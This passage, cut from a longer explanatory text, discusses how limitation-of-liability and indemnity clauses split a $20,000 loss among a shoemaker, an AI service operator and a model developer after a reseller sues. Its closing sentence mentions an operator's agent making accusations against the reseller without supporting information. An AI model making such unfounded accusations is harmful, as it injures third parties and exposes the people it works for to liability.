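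A limit on liability can have a similar effect. If the reseller sues the shoemaker instead and wins, the shoemaker may want to recover the $20,000 from the operator. If the operator's terms limit its liability to the $1,200 she paid in the past year, she could be left with $18,800 of the loss. The operator may also have promised to cover the model developer for claims over the service the operator built.

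None of these contracts binds the reseller, so he can collect from whichever party the court holds liable, and that party has to seek repayment itself. But the contracts affect how careful the operator is, since a company that can pass its losses on to clients has less reason to spend money on checks. A fairer contract would make the shoemaker pay for harm from false information she supplied, and the operator pay for harm from accusations its agent made without such information.
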